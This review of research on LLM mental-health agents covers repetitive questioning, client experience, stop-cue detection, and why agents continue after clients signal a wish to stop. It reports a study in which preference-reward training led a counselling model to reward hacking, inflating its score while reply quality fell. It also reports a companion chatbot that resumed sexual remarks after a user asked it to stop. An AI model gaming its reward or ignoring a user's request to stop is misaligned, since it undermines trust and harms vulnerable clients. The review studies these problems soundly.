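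Anchoring on the preceding turns doesn't explain the models' extra questions in the human sessions. Those sessions contained twice as many reflections as questions, so a model that copied those turns should have reflected more and asked less than it did in its own sessions. Instead, the models reflected less and asked more. Baldo and colleagues also tracked each move over the course of a session. The models' use of most moves stayed close to the therapists' throughout, but their use of questions, reflections and explanations did not.

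The Qwen test from Zhan and colleagues also suggests that copying is not the only cause. Each model continued conversations in which a human supporter had written all the earlier replies, so its context never included its own. Its stickiness was still about as high as that of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, whose contexts did include their own earlier replies. A habit of using the same four or five tactics in every reply would be enough to produce this result.

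Anchoring might still prolong a run of questions that began for another reason. Researchers could test this by keeping the client's words fixed, rewriting the therapist's earlier turns as either questions or reflections, and comparing what the model writes next, but none of these studies did.

### Rewarding one reply at a time

After an LLM's initial training, developers commonly train it further to write replies that people prefer. Baldo and colleagues suggest that this may be why models ask so many questions. Two months later, a team from the same company tested such training on a counselling model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). They started with a Qwen model that had already had some clinical training. At each step, the model received 32 conversations and wrote 16 replies to each. A reward model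 trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists scored every reply. The training then made replies more likely if they scored above the average for their conversation, and less likely otherwise.

To see which habits this encouraged, the researchers had another LLM look for undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, and it found 20. After 200 steps of training on the reward alone, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of these patterns. The average reply showed more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Another pattern was stacking several questions into one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues point out that a stacked question does no particular harm once, but becomes a problem when it appears everywhere.

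The reward kept rising while quality fell. The model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, with the steepest fall in the part that covers communication problems specific to AI. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model finds features that raise its reward without improving its replies.

A psychologist comparing two replies to the client with the letters may reasonably prefer the one with a thoughtful question, and may do the same at each of the next two turns. A model trained on these choices can learn to ask a question every time, although no one chose the whole series of questions. The reward model's input includes the earlier conversation, so it could in principle give a fifth question a lower score. Whether it does depends on how much the psychologists considered repetition when choosing between replies.

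Zhan and colleagues trained their two Qwen models with a different reward model, which scores the quality of a single counselling reply. Another LLM then rated, from 1 to 5, how much each reply encouraged the client to elaborate, including by asking questions. The average rose from 1.55 to 4.56 for the smaller model and from 1.64 to 4.85 for the larger one. Evidently, rewarding good individual replies can make a model invite the client to say more in nearly every reply.

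Stickiness also rose, from 0.51 to 0.65 and from 0.57 to 0.67. But the replies grew to about 200 words and six and a half tactics each. With that many tactics per reply, choosing at random from the ten would give a stickiness of at least 0.64 and 0.66. Fuller replies are therefore enough to explain the increase, though a client would still get much the same mixture of tactics every time.

People may prefer such mixtures. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first test, readers rated the LLM replies as more empathic than the human ones, even though the LLM replies followed a template. The readers were judging single replies, so they had no chance to tire of the pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice it after several interactions, but they did not test this.

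Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained the model on multi-turn conversations with a simulated client, but reward hacking still occurred. This weakens the idea that the problem comes only from training on one reply at a time. It doesn't show whether a reward for the course of a session would work better, because the reward model had still learned from preferences between replies. According to *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in CBT-based counselling, little research has systematically checked whether such models capture long-term therapeutic goals.

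### Instructions that hold the agent to a protocol

Developers often instruct an agent to follow a method such as CBT, and the agent can apply it too uniformly. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied 137 sessions with LLMs prompted to use CBT. In 110 of them, seven trained peer counsellors discussed their own problems with the LLMs, revising the prompts over 18 months. The other 27 used client messages from public counselling transcripts, and three licensed psychologists reviewed the LLM's replies.

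In several sessions, the LLM classified very different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, which means seeing things as all good or all bad. The client with the letters might say that the bank will take the house, and later that their father would be ashamed of them. The first thought is a prediction of disaster and the second is a guess about someone else's opinion, so a CBT therapist would probably examine them differently. An agent that calls both black-and-white thinking repeats a technique even if its wording changes. Iftikhar and colleagues describe this as high fidelity to the treatment with little clinical flexibility.

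The finding is somewhat credible because the problem persisted even though the peer counsellors kept revising the prompts and tried several models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3. But all of the models are old, and the researchers did not count how often the problem occurred or compare the same models with and without a CBT prompt. The models may have favoured black-and-white thinking because it is common in self-help writing, and the instruction to do CBT may only have triggered that existing tendency.

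Instructions can produce a run of questions more directly. The prompt from Baldo and colleagues instructed the model to spend several turns on any suggestion a client takes up, exploring the client's doubts, asking for concrete scenarios and connecting the suggestion to the client's history. A model that follows this closely will ask several questions about one small step, such as opening a letter. Instructions can also have a large effect on how often a model asks questions. In the experiment by Chiu and colleagues, one added line nearly doubled GPT-4's rate of questions about the client's experiences, though the experiment did not measure whether the extra questions came in runs.

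Some developers expect an agent with a fixed protocol to get stuck. *DeepSAGE* (2026) describes a CBT agent that moves through 11 stages and counts its turns in the current one. During training, its reward falls with each additional turn in a stage, to discourage "excessive looping". The penalty depends only on the number of turns, so the agent loses as much reward when a client needs many turns to work through one thought as when it keeps asking the same thing.

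## How do clients experience repetitive questioning?

Clients who complain about an agent's questions mostly say that it rephrases questions they have already answered. Some also felt pushed to talk about painful feelings. Others in the same studies found the questions useful, and one young person both complained about a prompt and found it useful. No one has yet shown that repeated questions make clients drop out or feel worse over time, partly because the studies that recorded complaints did not link them to those clients' outcomes.

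### Getting the same question in new words

MYLO (Manage Your Life Online) is a rule-based agent that does little except ask questions. It matches key terms in the client's latest message to choose from a set of questions its designers wrote. A client who mentions feeling nervous might be asked, "What do you do when you feel nervous?" Its rules stop it from repeating a question for at least 20 exchanges.

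In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave MYLO to 24 people aged 16 to 24 in Western Australia who had experienced anxiety or depression. After four weeks they spoke to 13 of them, and the biggest problem these users reported was looping. Some found the questions too similar. One 17-year-old described going in circles because MYLO would ask about something the user had just told it.

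Exact repeats can explain little of this. Users sent 20 messages or fewer in 80 of the 90 conversations, so the rule should have blocked any identical question within them (the same question could still have come up in a later conversation). But the rule only blocks identical wording. It would allow both "What happens when you pick up an envelope?" and "What goes through your mind when the post arrives?", even though the client with the unopened letters would have to answer each by explaining again that the letters make them feel sick. MYLO does almost nothing except ask questions, so its tactic stickiness for questions (how often one question follows another) is close to 1 however much the wording varies.

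Clients may be complaining about having to repeat themselves rather than about being asked several questions in a row. A question about something the client has just explained is irritating even if it is the only one in the session. MYLO chooses each question from the latest message alone, so poor memory probably causes some of the repetition.

Users of LLM agents report the same problem, even though these agents usually receive the whole conversation. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) tested a prototype from Spring Health on 125 US adults in three successive groups. Most had mild to moderate depression or anxiety. Users often called the conversations robotic or circular. One person in the first group said the chatbot kept asking the same questions in exactly the same language. Someone in the third group, who used a revised version,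 made the same complaint and added that a human could have changed direction. The study used an LLM to sort the comments into themes and did not count how many users felt this way.

Participants in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) disagreed about the chatbot's follow-up questions. One disliked that it always asked more, including questions they had already answered. Another felt that "it wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation". A third thought the follow-up questions had brought out important information.

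*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* found similar complaints among men who have sex with men and transgender women in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, who tried a chatbot for HIV and mental health support. They said it asked too many questions, asked three big ones at once, and returned to questions they had already answered. They also disliked its slow replies.

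A 17-year-old in the MYLO study found MYLO's requests to write more "a bit frustrating when I didn't have anything to add". At other times, the same requests helped this user expand on a thought and realise that the problem was more complicated than it had seemed. A 23-year-old approved of MYLO always asking questions, because they thought the client should do most of the talking in therapy. A fixed limit on questions would have removed some useful prompts along with the frustrating ones.

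Expectations may also affect how much repetition bothers people. A smaller group who tried MYLO in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, also said looping was the main problem. But the 2023 group rated the conversations as more of a hindrance (2.49 versus 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5), and six of the 13 users compared MYLO with ChatGPT or similar chatbots. The 2023 group had also used MYLO for twice as long, which gave them more time to notice the looping.

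### Feeling pressed for negative emotions

In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026), 38 US university students did CBT exercises at home over 15 days. Fourteen used a small talking robot, 12 used a text chatbot and 12 used worksheets. GPT-3.5 generated the replies for both the robot and the chatbot from the same short prompts.

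One student described the chatbot as "just trying to get the negative emotions out of me and nothing else". This resembles the interrogation that SAMHSA warns counsellors about. Another said they would leave a session more upset, thinking about "issues I wasn't already thinking about". A third was "completely relieved and less stressed" by the end. Most of the chatbot group appreciated the conversations overall.

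Feeling pressed and feeling upset afterwards may have different causes. People examine negative thoughts in a CBT exercise, which can be unpleasant however gentle the agent is. Some of the students who used robots also reported lower mood after thinking about what was stressing them. One student who used a worksheet, with no agent to press them, felt stressed afterwards because the problem was still there. The upset is therefore weak evidence against the chatbot's questioning in particular.

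GPT-3.5 also ended some sessions too soon. One chatbot user complained that it "does cut you off at the end", and students who used robots were frustrated when the robots tried to end sessions early. Some in both groups had to work to keep the conversation going, and fewer questions from the model would not have helped them.

Developers can also cause cut-offs while trying to fix another problem. The first users of the Spring Health chatbot wanted more guidance on session length, so the company introduced timed sessions, but some later users were annoyed when the timer interrupted them. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a randomised comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, one participant instead found it overwhelming that the app kept responding no matter what, and wanted built-in limits on daily and weekly use.

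### Why some people feel in control of the pace

In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 UK adults with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, 18 of whom used ChatGPT for support. Five of the 20 valued control over the pace and direction of the conversation. One liked having time to find the right words while typing. Another said of ChatGPT, "If there's things that you don't want to discuss, it won't discuss it". A third liked being able to reject a piece of advice and ask for another.

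This may not contradict the student who felt pressed, because the two were using different systems in different circumstances. People who open ChatGPT on their own usually decide what the conversation is for, and ChatGPT has no exercise to return to. The students' chatbot had instructions to act as a therapist using a particular CBT technique, and the students had to complete an exercise every day for the first eight days to stay in the study. Purohit and Heuer also recruited people who were currently using LLMs for support, so their sample excluded anyone who had already given up in irritation.

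ChatGPT can also be repetitive, but users may notice it more in the answers than in the questions. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, people who had found ChatGPT ineffective called its responses excessive, repetitive or too generic. One woman asked it to play a therapist and still found its answers general and obvious.

Some people in the UK interviews wanted more questions. One man thought ChatGPT should start with a questionnaire, as a clinician would, because otherwise it "goes in kind of blind". The man who liked that ChatGPT left unwanted topics alone also wanted a daily check-in with a specific set of questions. He also regretted that it couldn't return to a subject when the time was right, as a therapist can. A person can want predictable questions and a well-timed return to a hard subject and still dislike a new question after every message.

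Purohit and Heuer call the sense of control an illusion, because a distressed person may steer the conversation somewhere unhelpful, whereas a therapist is trained to judge whether to stay with a topic. "Illusion" seems too strong, because these users really could change the subject. The interviews can't show whether doing so helped them, just as the students' dislike of being pressed can't show that the pressing was bad for them.

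### Repetition and willingness to return

Zhan and colleagues did compare repetition with users' opinions of a conversation. For 69 of their conversations between people and LLMs, users rated several statements from 1 to 5, including "I would use this AI agent again". Conversations with higher average stickiness tended to get lower ratings on that statement (ρ = −0.287, p = 0.017). Here, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the conversations on one measure matches their order on the other. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for no relation.

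A correlation of −0.287 is fairly weak. Squaring it gives 0.08, so the ranking by stickiness accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by willingness to return. In a random pair of conversations with different ratings, the one with more repetition would have the lower rating roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The estimate is also very uncertain because there are only 69 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05, which is almost no correlation, to about −0.5.

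This was also the only one of the eight correlations Zhan and colleagues tested that had a p-value below 0.05. They compared stickiness and the number of new tactics per turn with four ratings each. If nothing were related and the eight tests were independent, at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower would still turn up about 13% of the time. The usual strict correction for eight tests requires a p-value of about 0.006 or lower. All four correlations with stickiness were negative, but this adds only a little support because ratings of the same conversation tend to move together.

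Zhan and colleagues treat the result as direct evidence that repetition has consequences for users, but even a much stronger correlation wouldn't be direct evidence of that. When an LLM can't help with someone's problem, it may repeat the same advice, and the person may see no point in returning because they weren't helped, not because of the repetition. The result is even weaker evidence about repeated questions, since these LLMs mostly repeated advice. The study also didn't check whether users actually returned.

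### Dropout and symptoms

Three of these projects recorded complaints as well as dropout and symptoms, but none tested whether people who faced more repetition did worse. Among the 13 MYLO users who finished, distress about their main problems fell by an average of 3.77 points on a 20-point scale, which is a large change. Yet all users together rated 41% of conversations unhelpful and 16% helpful. The study had no control group, so the distress might have fallen anyway. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match anyone's distress to their use of MYLO.

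Wrightson-Hester and colleagues report that repetitive or generic questions made users disengage from a conversation. This may be partly why the study lost 11 of its 24 participants, but seven of the 24 had already missed the first weekly survey, after a complicated login process. Only four participants let the researchers read their conversations, which is too few to compare those who stayed with those who left.

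In the student study, general distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. This is weak evidence that the chatbot failed to help because it pressed people, since the robot used the same model and prompts, and its sessions had about as many turns (12.0 on average, against 11.3 for the chatbot). The chatbot group also started with the lowest average distress, so it had less room to improve. With only 12 people in that group, the results are compatible with anything from an average worsening of 11 points to an improvement of 15, a range that includes the robot group's improvement of 9.

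The attendance figures show no sign that the chatbot drove students away. When the exercises became optional for the last seven days, the chatbot group did them on an average of 3.7 days, the robot group on 2.1 and the worksheet group on 1.1. These differences could be due to chance. Two students had left the chatbot group early, the same number as in the worksheet group.

The Spring Health pilot kept 95% of participants for two weeks, and their depression and anxiety fell modestly, again without a control group. Graupensperger found that people who at first found the replies personalised improved somewhat more (a correlation of −0.29 with the change in symptoms). Repeated questions could make replies feel less personal, but the study did not measure repetition. Its high retention is poor evidence that users tolerated the repetition, because participants earned US$50 for each week they used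 the chatbot for at least an hour. To find out whether too many questions drive clients away, researchers would need to randomly assign people to versions of an agent that ask more or fewer questions, and see who returns without being paid.

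## How do clients show that they want to stop, and can a model detect it?

A stop cue is anything a client says or does that shows a wish to end a line of questions, a topic, an exercise or the session. Clients may say directly that they want to stop, but many show it less directly. Software can recognise many plain goodbyes, but fainter cues, such as replies that get shorter, are harder to detect, and people often miss them too. Recent LLMs have done well on scripted and simulated examples, but these are probably easier to read than a real client who has gone quiet. Because most messages in a session aren't stop cues, even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

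### Cues from plain to faint

The table runs roughly from plain to faint, with examples from the client who hasn't opened the bank's letters.

| Stop cue | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "Can we stop this?" | Little, but "this" could be the exercise, the subject or the session |
| Farewell | "Right, I'm off. Bye." | Little, though an abrupt goodbye can express anger |
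| Thanks | "Thanks, that helps." | Politeness before the next point |
| Change of subject | "My sister's moving house, by the way." | The sister may have something to do with the letters |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know what I'd feel." | An honest answer, or a client who is still thinking |
| Shrinking replies | "Yeah." Then "Suppose." | The way this client always types |
| No reply | Nothing for ten minutes | The doorbell, tears, or a long answer in progress |

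Psychotherapists have studied the subtler signs on this list as part of a wider problem, strain in the working relationship between client and therapist, which they call a rupture. In a confrontation rupture the client pushes against the therapist or the work, and in a withdrawal rupture the client pulls back. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the signs of withdrawal from the Rupture Resolution Rating System, a standard scheme for coding sessions. They include minimal replies, denial, vague or abstract talk, stories that lead away from the subject, self-criticism, and laughing about something painful.

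The scheme also counts deference as withdrawal. The client with the letters might say, "You're right, I'll open one tomorrow," just to end the discussion. An agent could easily mistake this for progress, because the client has agreed to open a letter.

Some clients who withdraw want to stop, but others may be hoping that the therapist will notice and ask what is wrong. A client can also want to stop without being withdrawn, and say goodbye in good spirits.

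### How people close a conversation

Ending a conversation takes some cooperation, as Schegloff and Sacks showed in *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 study of recorded talk. Whenever one person finishes speaking, someone else can speak, so ordinary turn-taking doesn't end a conversation by itself. If one person simply stops talking, the other may take the silence for anger or rudeness. People therefore end with a pair of turns, such as "Bye" and "Bye". The second shows that the other person has understood and agrees.

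Speakers also usually prepare for the goodbye. When a topic has run out, one of them may say just "O.K." or "We-ell", which Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing. The speaker passes up the chance to add anything and gives the other person an opening to raise something new. The closing has begun if the other person also passes ("O.K."), but if they raise a new subject, the conversation can continue for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page 20. *Closing Up Closings* (2002) describes such remarks as potential closings that the other person can accept or decline.

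An agent that always asks another question will decline every one of these offers. Suppose the client with the letters writes, "OK. Well, that's useful," and the agent asks what made it useful. This isn't rude by the rules of ordinary conversation, because the client left room for a new subject. But the client now has to answer and then find another way to end the conversation. "I gotta go" works better. According to Schegloff and Sacks, it can interrupt a topic and, unlike "O.K.", doesn't specifically invite the other person to bring up more.

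Their analysis also explains why a list of closing phrases can't be enough to detect that a client wants to stop. "OK" and "thank you" have many uses, and listeners tell which one is meant by where the words occur in the conversation. "Why don't you lie down and take a nap?" is grammatically a question, yet near the end of a phone call people hear it as a move to hang up. A detector therefore needs at least the preceding turns. In text, it also lacks the falling intonation that marks a closing "OK".

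Clients may feel less social pressure to say goodbye to an agent than to a person. A friend would want an explanation if someone hung up without a word, but closing an app offends nobody. Some clients therefore probably leave without a farewell, and the model has only their silence to interpret.

### How well people notice

People are poor at judging when someone else wants to stop. In 2021 the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and colleagues published two studies covering 932 conversations. In one, 806 people recalled their latest face-to-face conversation, mostly with someone they knew well (Loughborough University, *Conversations, and how we end them*). In the other, pairs of strangers talked for as long as they liked. Only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted (Harvard Gazette, *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?*, 2021).

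That figure overstates the problem, because two people who want different lengths can't both get their way. A more useful one comes from Mastroianni's own account, *Do conversations end when people want them to?* (Experimental History). Only 30% of the conversations for which he had data from both people ended when even one of them wanted. In almost half, both people thought the conversation was too long or both thought it was too short. The paper's abstract, which The Living Library quotes, adds that people had little idea when their partners wanted to end. On average, the desired length differed from the actual length by about half the conversation.

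One of the two studies relied on memory, which may miss a brief wish to leave. Therapy sessions also usually have a fixed length, so neither person has to guess when to finish. The therapist still has to judge how the client is reacting to the work, and training may not help much with that. In one study of 29 first sessions, trainee therapists and volunteer clients reviewed the videotape. The clients reported the reactions they had shown and those they had hidden, and the therapists tried to identify them. The therapists did better than chance at recognising when a client felt supported, but worse than chance at recognising negative reactions. Experienced therapists might do better, but the result suggests that some clients give a therapist very little evidence of how they feel, and an agent that reads only their words would usually have less.

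### Detectors trained on conversations

Researchers had built detectors for faint cues before LLMs became common. For *HERALD* (2021), Liang, Liang and Yu read conversations with social chatbots and sorted signs of disengagement into four groups:

- complaints about the chatbot ("You already asked me that")
- dislike of the topic ("It's boring")
- requests to change the topic or end the conversation
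- replies that end on something non-positive, such as "No", "I don't know", "Yeah" or "Hmm"

They turned these into rules and used the rules to label thousands of user turns automatically. They then estimated which labels made predictions worse on a small hand-labelled set, flipped those labels, and trained a language model on the result. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 86% on both a spoken and a typed dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of disengaged turns and the percentage of engaged turns that the model classified correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

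The faint cues, grouped as non-positive endings, mattered most. Without them, the balanced accuracy of the rules alone fell from 78% to 58% on the spoken data and from 77% to 68% on the typed data. The group covered about 20% of spoken replies and 5% of typed ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that people who answer aloud have less time to think and so say "I'm not sure" more often. If so, many of these replies show hesitation rather than a wish to stop. The rules partly allow for this by ignoring an "I don't know" when the user goes on to say more.

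Some of the mistakes would matter in therapy. Speech recognition dropped the word "don't" from a user's refusal to keep talking about movies, so the rules classified a request to stop as a request to continue. The finished detector also missed a user who changed the subject by answering a question about movies with "I have a question for you social bot". Two of the researchers judged who was disengaged, so the 86% figure measures agreement with them, not with the users. The figure also comes from small talk, whereas in therapy "I don't know" may be the start of a useful answer rather than a sign of disengagement.

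An end classifier judges only whether someone wants to finish. Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, needed one because when LLMs play both client and supporter, they tend to keep thanking each other and saying goodbye. Their classifier uses the words in two consecutive messages. For training, they counted an example as an ending if the conversation had lasted more than six turns and contained a phrase such as "take care" or "see you soon". They labelled the test examples by hand. The classifier caught 70% of the real endings (a recall of 0.70) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the messages that weren't endings.

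The classifier missed 30% of endings, even though LLMs tend to say goodbye at length. Madani and Srihari accepted this to avoid cutting conversations short, since a missed ending only added some pleasantries, but it is worse for a real client. The classifier also learned from farewell phrases, so there is little reason to expect it to notice a client whose answers are getting shorter.

*Hanging in the Balance* (2025), by Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, examines 1,000 conversations between human counsellors and people who contacted Crisis Text Line, a US text-message support service. People abandoned half of these conversations, and after the other half they reported that the counsellor had helped. The researchers removed the last three turns of each conversation, which took out the explicit signs of an ending. A model trained on 5,000 other conversations then predicted the outcome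 with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier messages therefore often contain signs of how a conversation will end.

This result doesn't show that the model detected a wish to stop. The researchers identified abandonment from the counsellor's last message, for instance if the counsellor wrote that they hadn't heard from the person for a while or asked a question that got no answer. This method counts someone whose phone died the same as someone who was fed up. The comparison also leaves out people who said goodbye but didn't report that the counsellor had helped, and these cases are probably harder to predict.

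Nguyen and colleagues also looked for pivotal moments, when the next reply matters most. At each point they had an LLM write ten possible counsellor replies, and they predicted the chance of abandonment after each one. The spread of these predictions is the measure:

PIV = Var[P(abandonment | conversation so far, possible reply)]

If all ten replies lead to about the same prediction, the choice between them hardly matters. Real counsellors took an average of 102 seconds to answer when the predictions varied widely, compared with 95 seconds when they varied little. Wide variation was more common when the client was unsure how to proceed, asked for advice or disclosed something significant. None of these is a stop cue in itself, which suggests that an agent could lose a client when nothing looks wrong.

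### Tests with recent LLMs

Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short scenes between a client and a chatbot, based on the manual for the rupture scheme. Each scene had about five turns and contained one or two kinds of rupture. ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 all chose the right category out of six for every scene. The 22 human experts, who each saw seven scenes, were right 73% of the time. With 14 finer categories, the models scored between 90% and 100%, and the experts scored 56%.

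This doesn't mean that the models understand clients better than the experts do, because an answer counted as right when it agreed with the manual. Experts who knew the manual's scheme agreed with it more often (80%) than those who didn't (64%), while years of practice made no clear difference. In one scene, all seven experts saw minimal responses, a form of withdrawal, where the official label was defensiveness, so the label itself may be wrong.

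The models mostly quoted explicit phrases from the client and matched them to a category. The experts looked at how the client's replies changed over several turns, and said when they weren't sure. One pointed out that short answers might mean disengagement or might be normal for that client, and that nobody could tell which from the scene. Every scene also contained a rupture, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would see one in a session that was going well.

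*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did measure false alarms. Its system, ALLY, simulates a client whose hidden state changes when the counsellor does something the client is sensitive to, such as pressing for detail. An observer that reads only the conversation tries to detect the resulting strain, or rupture. In 228 sessions, it detected 81% of 117 minor ruptures and 97% of 59 major ones within two counsellor turns. It raised a false alarm on 0.5% of the turns outside ruptures, or about once every eight sessions.

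These are the best figures here, and they come from the most favourable conditions. The same LLM, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the clients and served as the observer. Each client had instructions to show strain in ways taken from the rupture scheme, and the observer looked for the same kinds of strain. Chai and colleagues expect real clients to show strain more subtly and warn against applying these detection rates to them.

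In one of their sessions, the client gives a faint cue that a detector looking for farewells would miss. The client, Marcus, is afraid of going to the cinema alone, and the counsellor keeps asking for his exact thoughts and sensations. His answers shrink to "I don't know. It's probably nothing." When the counsellor remarks that his answers have become shorter, Marcus says he felt pushed to come up with details.

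Another detector, RECAP, looks for client resistance in Chinese text counselling. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* and give its reported accuracy as 91.41%. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret when the target is rare. If one message in 40 is a stop cue, a program that never flags a message is 97.5% accurate.

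### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a client sends 40 messages in a session and one of them is a stop cue. A detector has a recall of 0.70, like the *ESC-Judge* classifier, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 5% is an assumption, higher than the 1% that Madani and Srihari measured, because shrinking replies are easier to misread than farewells. The detector will then raise 0.70 true alarms per session on average, and 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

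0.70 / (0.70 + 1.95) = 0.26

or about a quarter. In a session without any stop cue, it would still raise two alarms, both false.

| Stop cues in 40 messages | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.70 | 1.95 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5% | 3.50 | 1.75 | 67% |

The second row uses the false-alarm rate that Madani and Srihari measured. In their test, about 96% of alarms were right, as calculated from the recall and the F1 score of 0.81. That share is higher than in the second row because endings were more common. Their figures imply that endings made up more than a quarter of the test examples, compared with one message in 40 here. A developer who reads only the test result would expect far fewer false alarms than clients would get.

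*HERALD* has the same problem. About 11% of the hand-labelled turns in its typed dataset showed disengagement. If the detector was equally accurate on engaged and disengaged turns, only about 44% of its alarms there were correct, despite its balanced accuracy of 86%.

A developer could have the agent wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, a double false alarm would occur about once in ten sessions, but the client would have to give the cue twice, and the detector would catch both cues only 49% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a client who always writes "yeah" may set off the detector with every message. Comparing each reply with the same client's earlier ones should reduce these repeated false alarms, although a client who starts the session fed up would then look normal.

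### What to do with an uncertain alarm

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if a needless response would do less than about 36% of the harm of ignoring a real cue, since there are 0.70 true alarms for every 1.95 false ones (0.70 / 1.95 = 0.36). Skipping the next question easily meets that condition, but ending the session doesn't, because three times out of four it would abandon someone who wanted to talk.

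After a faint cue, the agent can therefore reflect what the client has said and ask nothing. This helps a client who is tired of questions, does little harm otherwise, and gives a client who wants to leave an easy opportunity to say so. A process check, which asks the client whether the questions are all right, is more noticeable. If every alarm led to one, the client in the example would get two or three per session, and the checks would themselves become repetitive. The human therapists in the August 2026 comparison made about one process check every 37 turns.

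Asking whether the client wants to continue makes more sense when several cues suggest that they want to stop, for instance when their replies have become shorter and they have also changed the subject. The wording matters because some clients hide discomfort and may politely say yes to "Is this okay?" "We can leave the letters there for today or carry on, whichever you prefer" presents stopping as one of two ordinary choices, and may be easier to answer honestly.

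Chai and colleagues similarly match the response to the severity of the strain. Their counsellor answers a minor strain with a single check-in, for example by adjusting the activity. After a major strain, it pauses the exercise, asks what felt difficult, acknowledges its own part and agrees with the client how to continue. If the client says nothing is wrong, it returns to the original work. That seems right as a default, but a client who says this out of politeness will continue to give cues, so the agent should keep looking for them.

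The agent doesn't need this caution when the cue is plain. If a client says goodbye, the agent can say goodbye too. If a client asks to stop an exercise, it can stop at once and then find out whether the client wants to do something else. A mistaken goodbye in a text chat is easy to undo as long as the client can still write. If the client goes silent, the agent can send one short message that doesn't require an answer and then wait.

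A yes-or-no detector also doesn't show whether the client is tired of the questions, the topic, the exercise or the session. *HERALD* groups requests to change the topic with requests to end the conversation, and the *ESC-Judge* classifier detects only the end of the conversation. Until a detector can distinguish all four cases, the safest first response to a faint cue is one that suits most of them. A reflection that lets the client either speak or leave comes closest to that.

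## Why do agents keep going after a client has signalled a wish to stop?

An agent may keep going because it missed the stop cue, or because it recognised the cue and still didn't stop. Suppose the client with the unopened letters writes, "Can we leave this for today?" If the agent answers, "What did the last letter say?", we can't tell which happened. If it answers, "Of course. What made you want to leave it?", it recognised the request but asked about the subject anyway, so better detection wouldn't help that client.

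Some real chatbots behave this way. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a woman who told her Character.AI companion to stop making sexual remarks. The chatbot apologised and then started again.

Agents may miss or ignore a stop cue for at least three reasons: the developer's instructions, the way the model tends to respond when a client resists, and the company's interest in longer conversations. Instructions can clearly keep a session open. The evidence on resistance comes from simulated clients, and it shows agents handling resistance poorly more than refusing to stop. Companion apps often try to keep people talking after they say goodbye, but there is little evidence that therapy agents do.

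### Instructions that keep a session open

Baldo and colleagues instructed their therapist models not to initiate endings, to avoid wrap-up questions until the client had clearly run out of things to discuss, and to invite a new topic after exploring the current one in depth. This left the client to decide when to end the session, so a model that followed the prompt should still have accepted a plain goodbye. But if a client only hinted at stopping, for example by saying "OK. Well, that's useful" after a long discussion, the prompt required a new topic, even if the model recognised the remark as an offer to finish.

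The simulated client had stricter rules. It had to send at least 40 messages before ending the chat and discuss at least four topics for 10 to 12 exchanges each. If the therapist tried to wrap up, the client had to refuse and say there was more to talk about. If the conversation was running out early, it had to bring up something new, such as a worry or a memory. When the therapist suggested an exercise, the client had to spend several messages on questions and doubts about it.

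A test like this can't reveal a missed stop cue, because the client has instructions not to give one. The quantity of interest is

miss rate = stop cues the agent fails to act on / stop cues the client gives

and with no cues it is 0/0. An agent that would never let anyone leave gets the same result as one that would stop at once. After 40 messages the client could end the chat with a command, whatever the therapist model wrote, so even then the model had no power to keep it there.

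The rules also affect cues about topics and exercises. A real client who keeps objecting to an exercise may want to drop it, but this client objects because it has instructions to keep discussing the exercise, so the agent is right to carry on.

There are good reasons for such rules. Madani and Srihari found that two LLMs left to talk to each other tend to slide into thanks and farewells. Baldo and colleagues also needed sessions comparable to human ones. In the samples the psychologists labelled, the simulated sessions averaged 48.7 therapist turns and the human sessions 45.7 (counting at most the first 60 turns of each). Much shorter sessions would have left little room for moves that tend to come late, such as planning a next step. An agent that initiates the end of a session can also cut people off, which annoyed some students who did CBT exercises with a robot.

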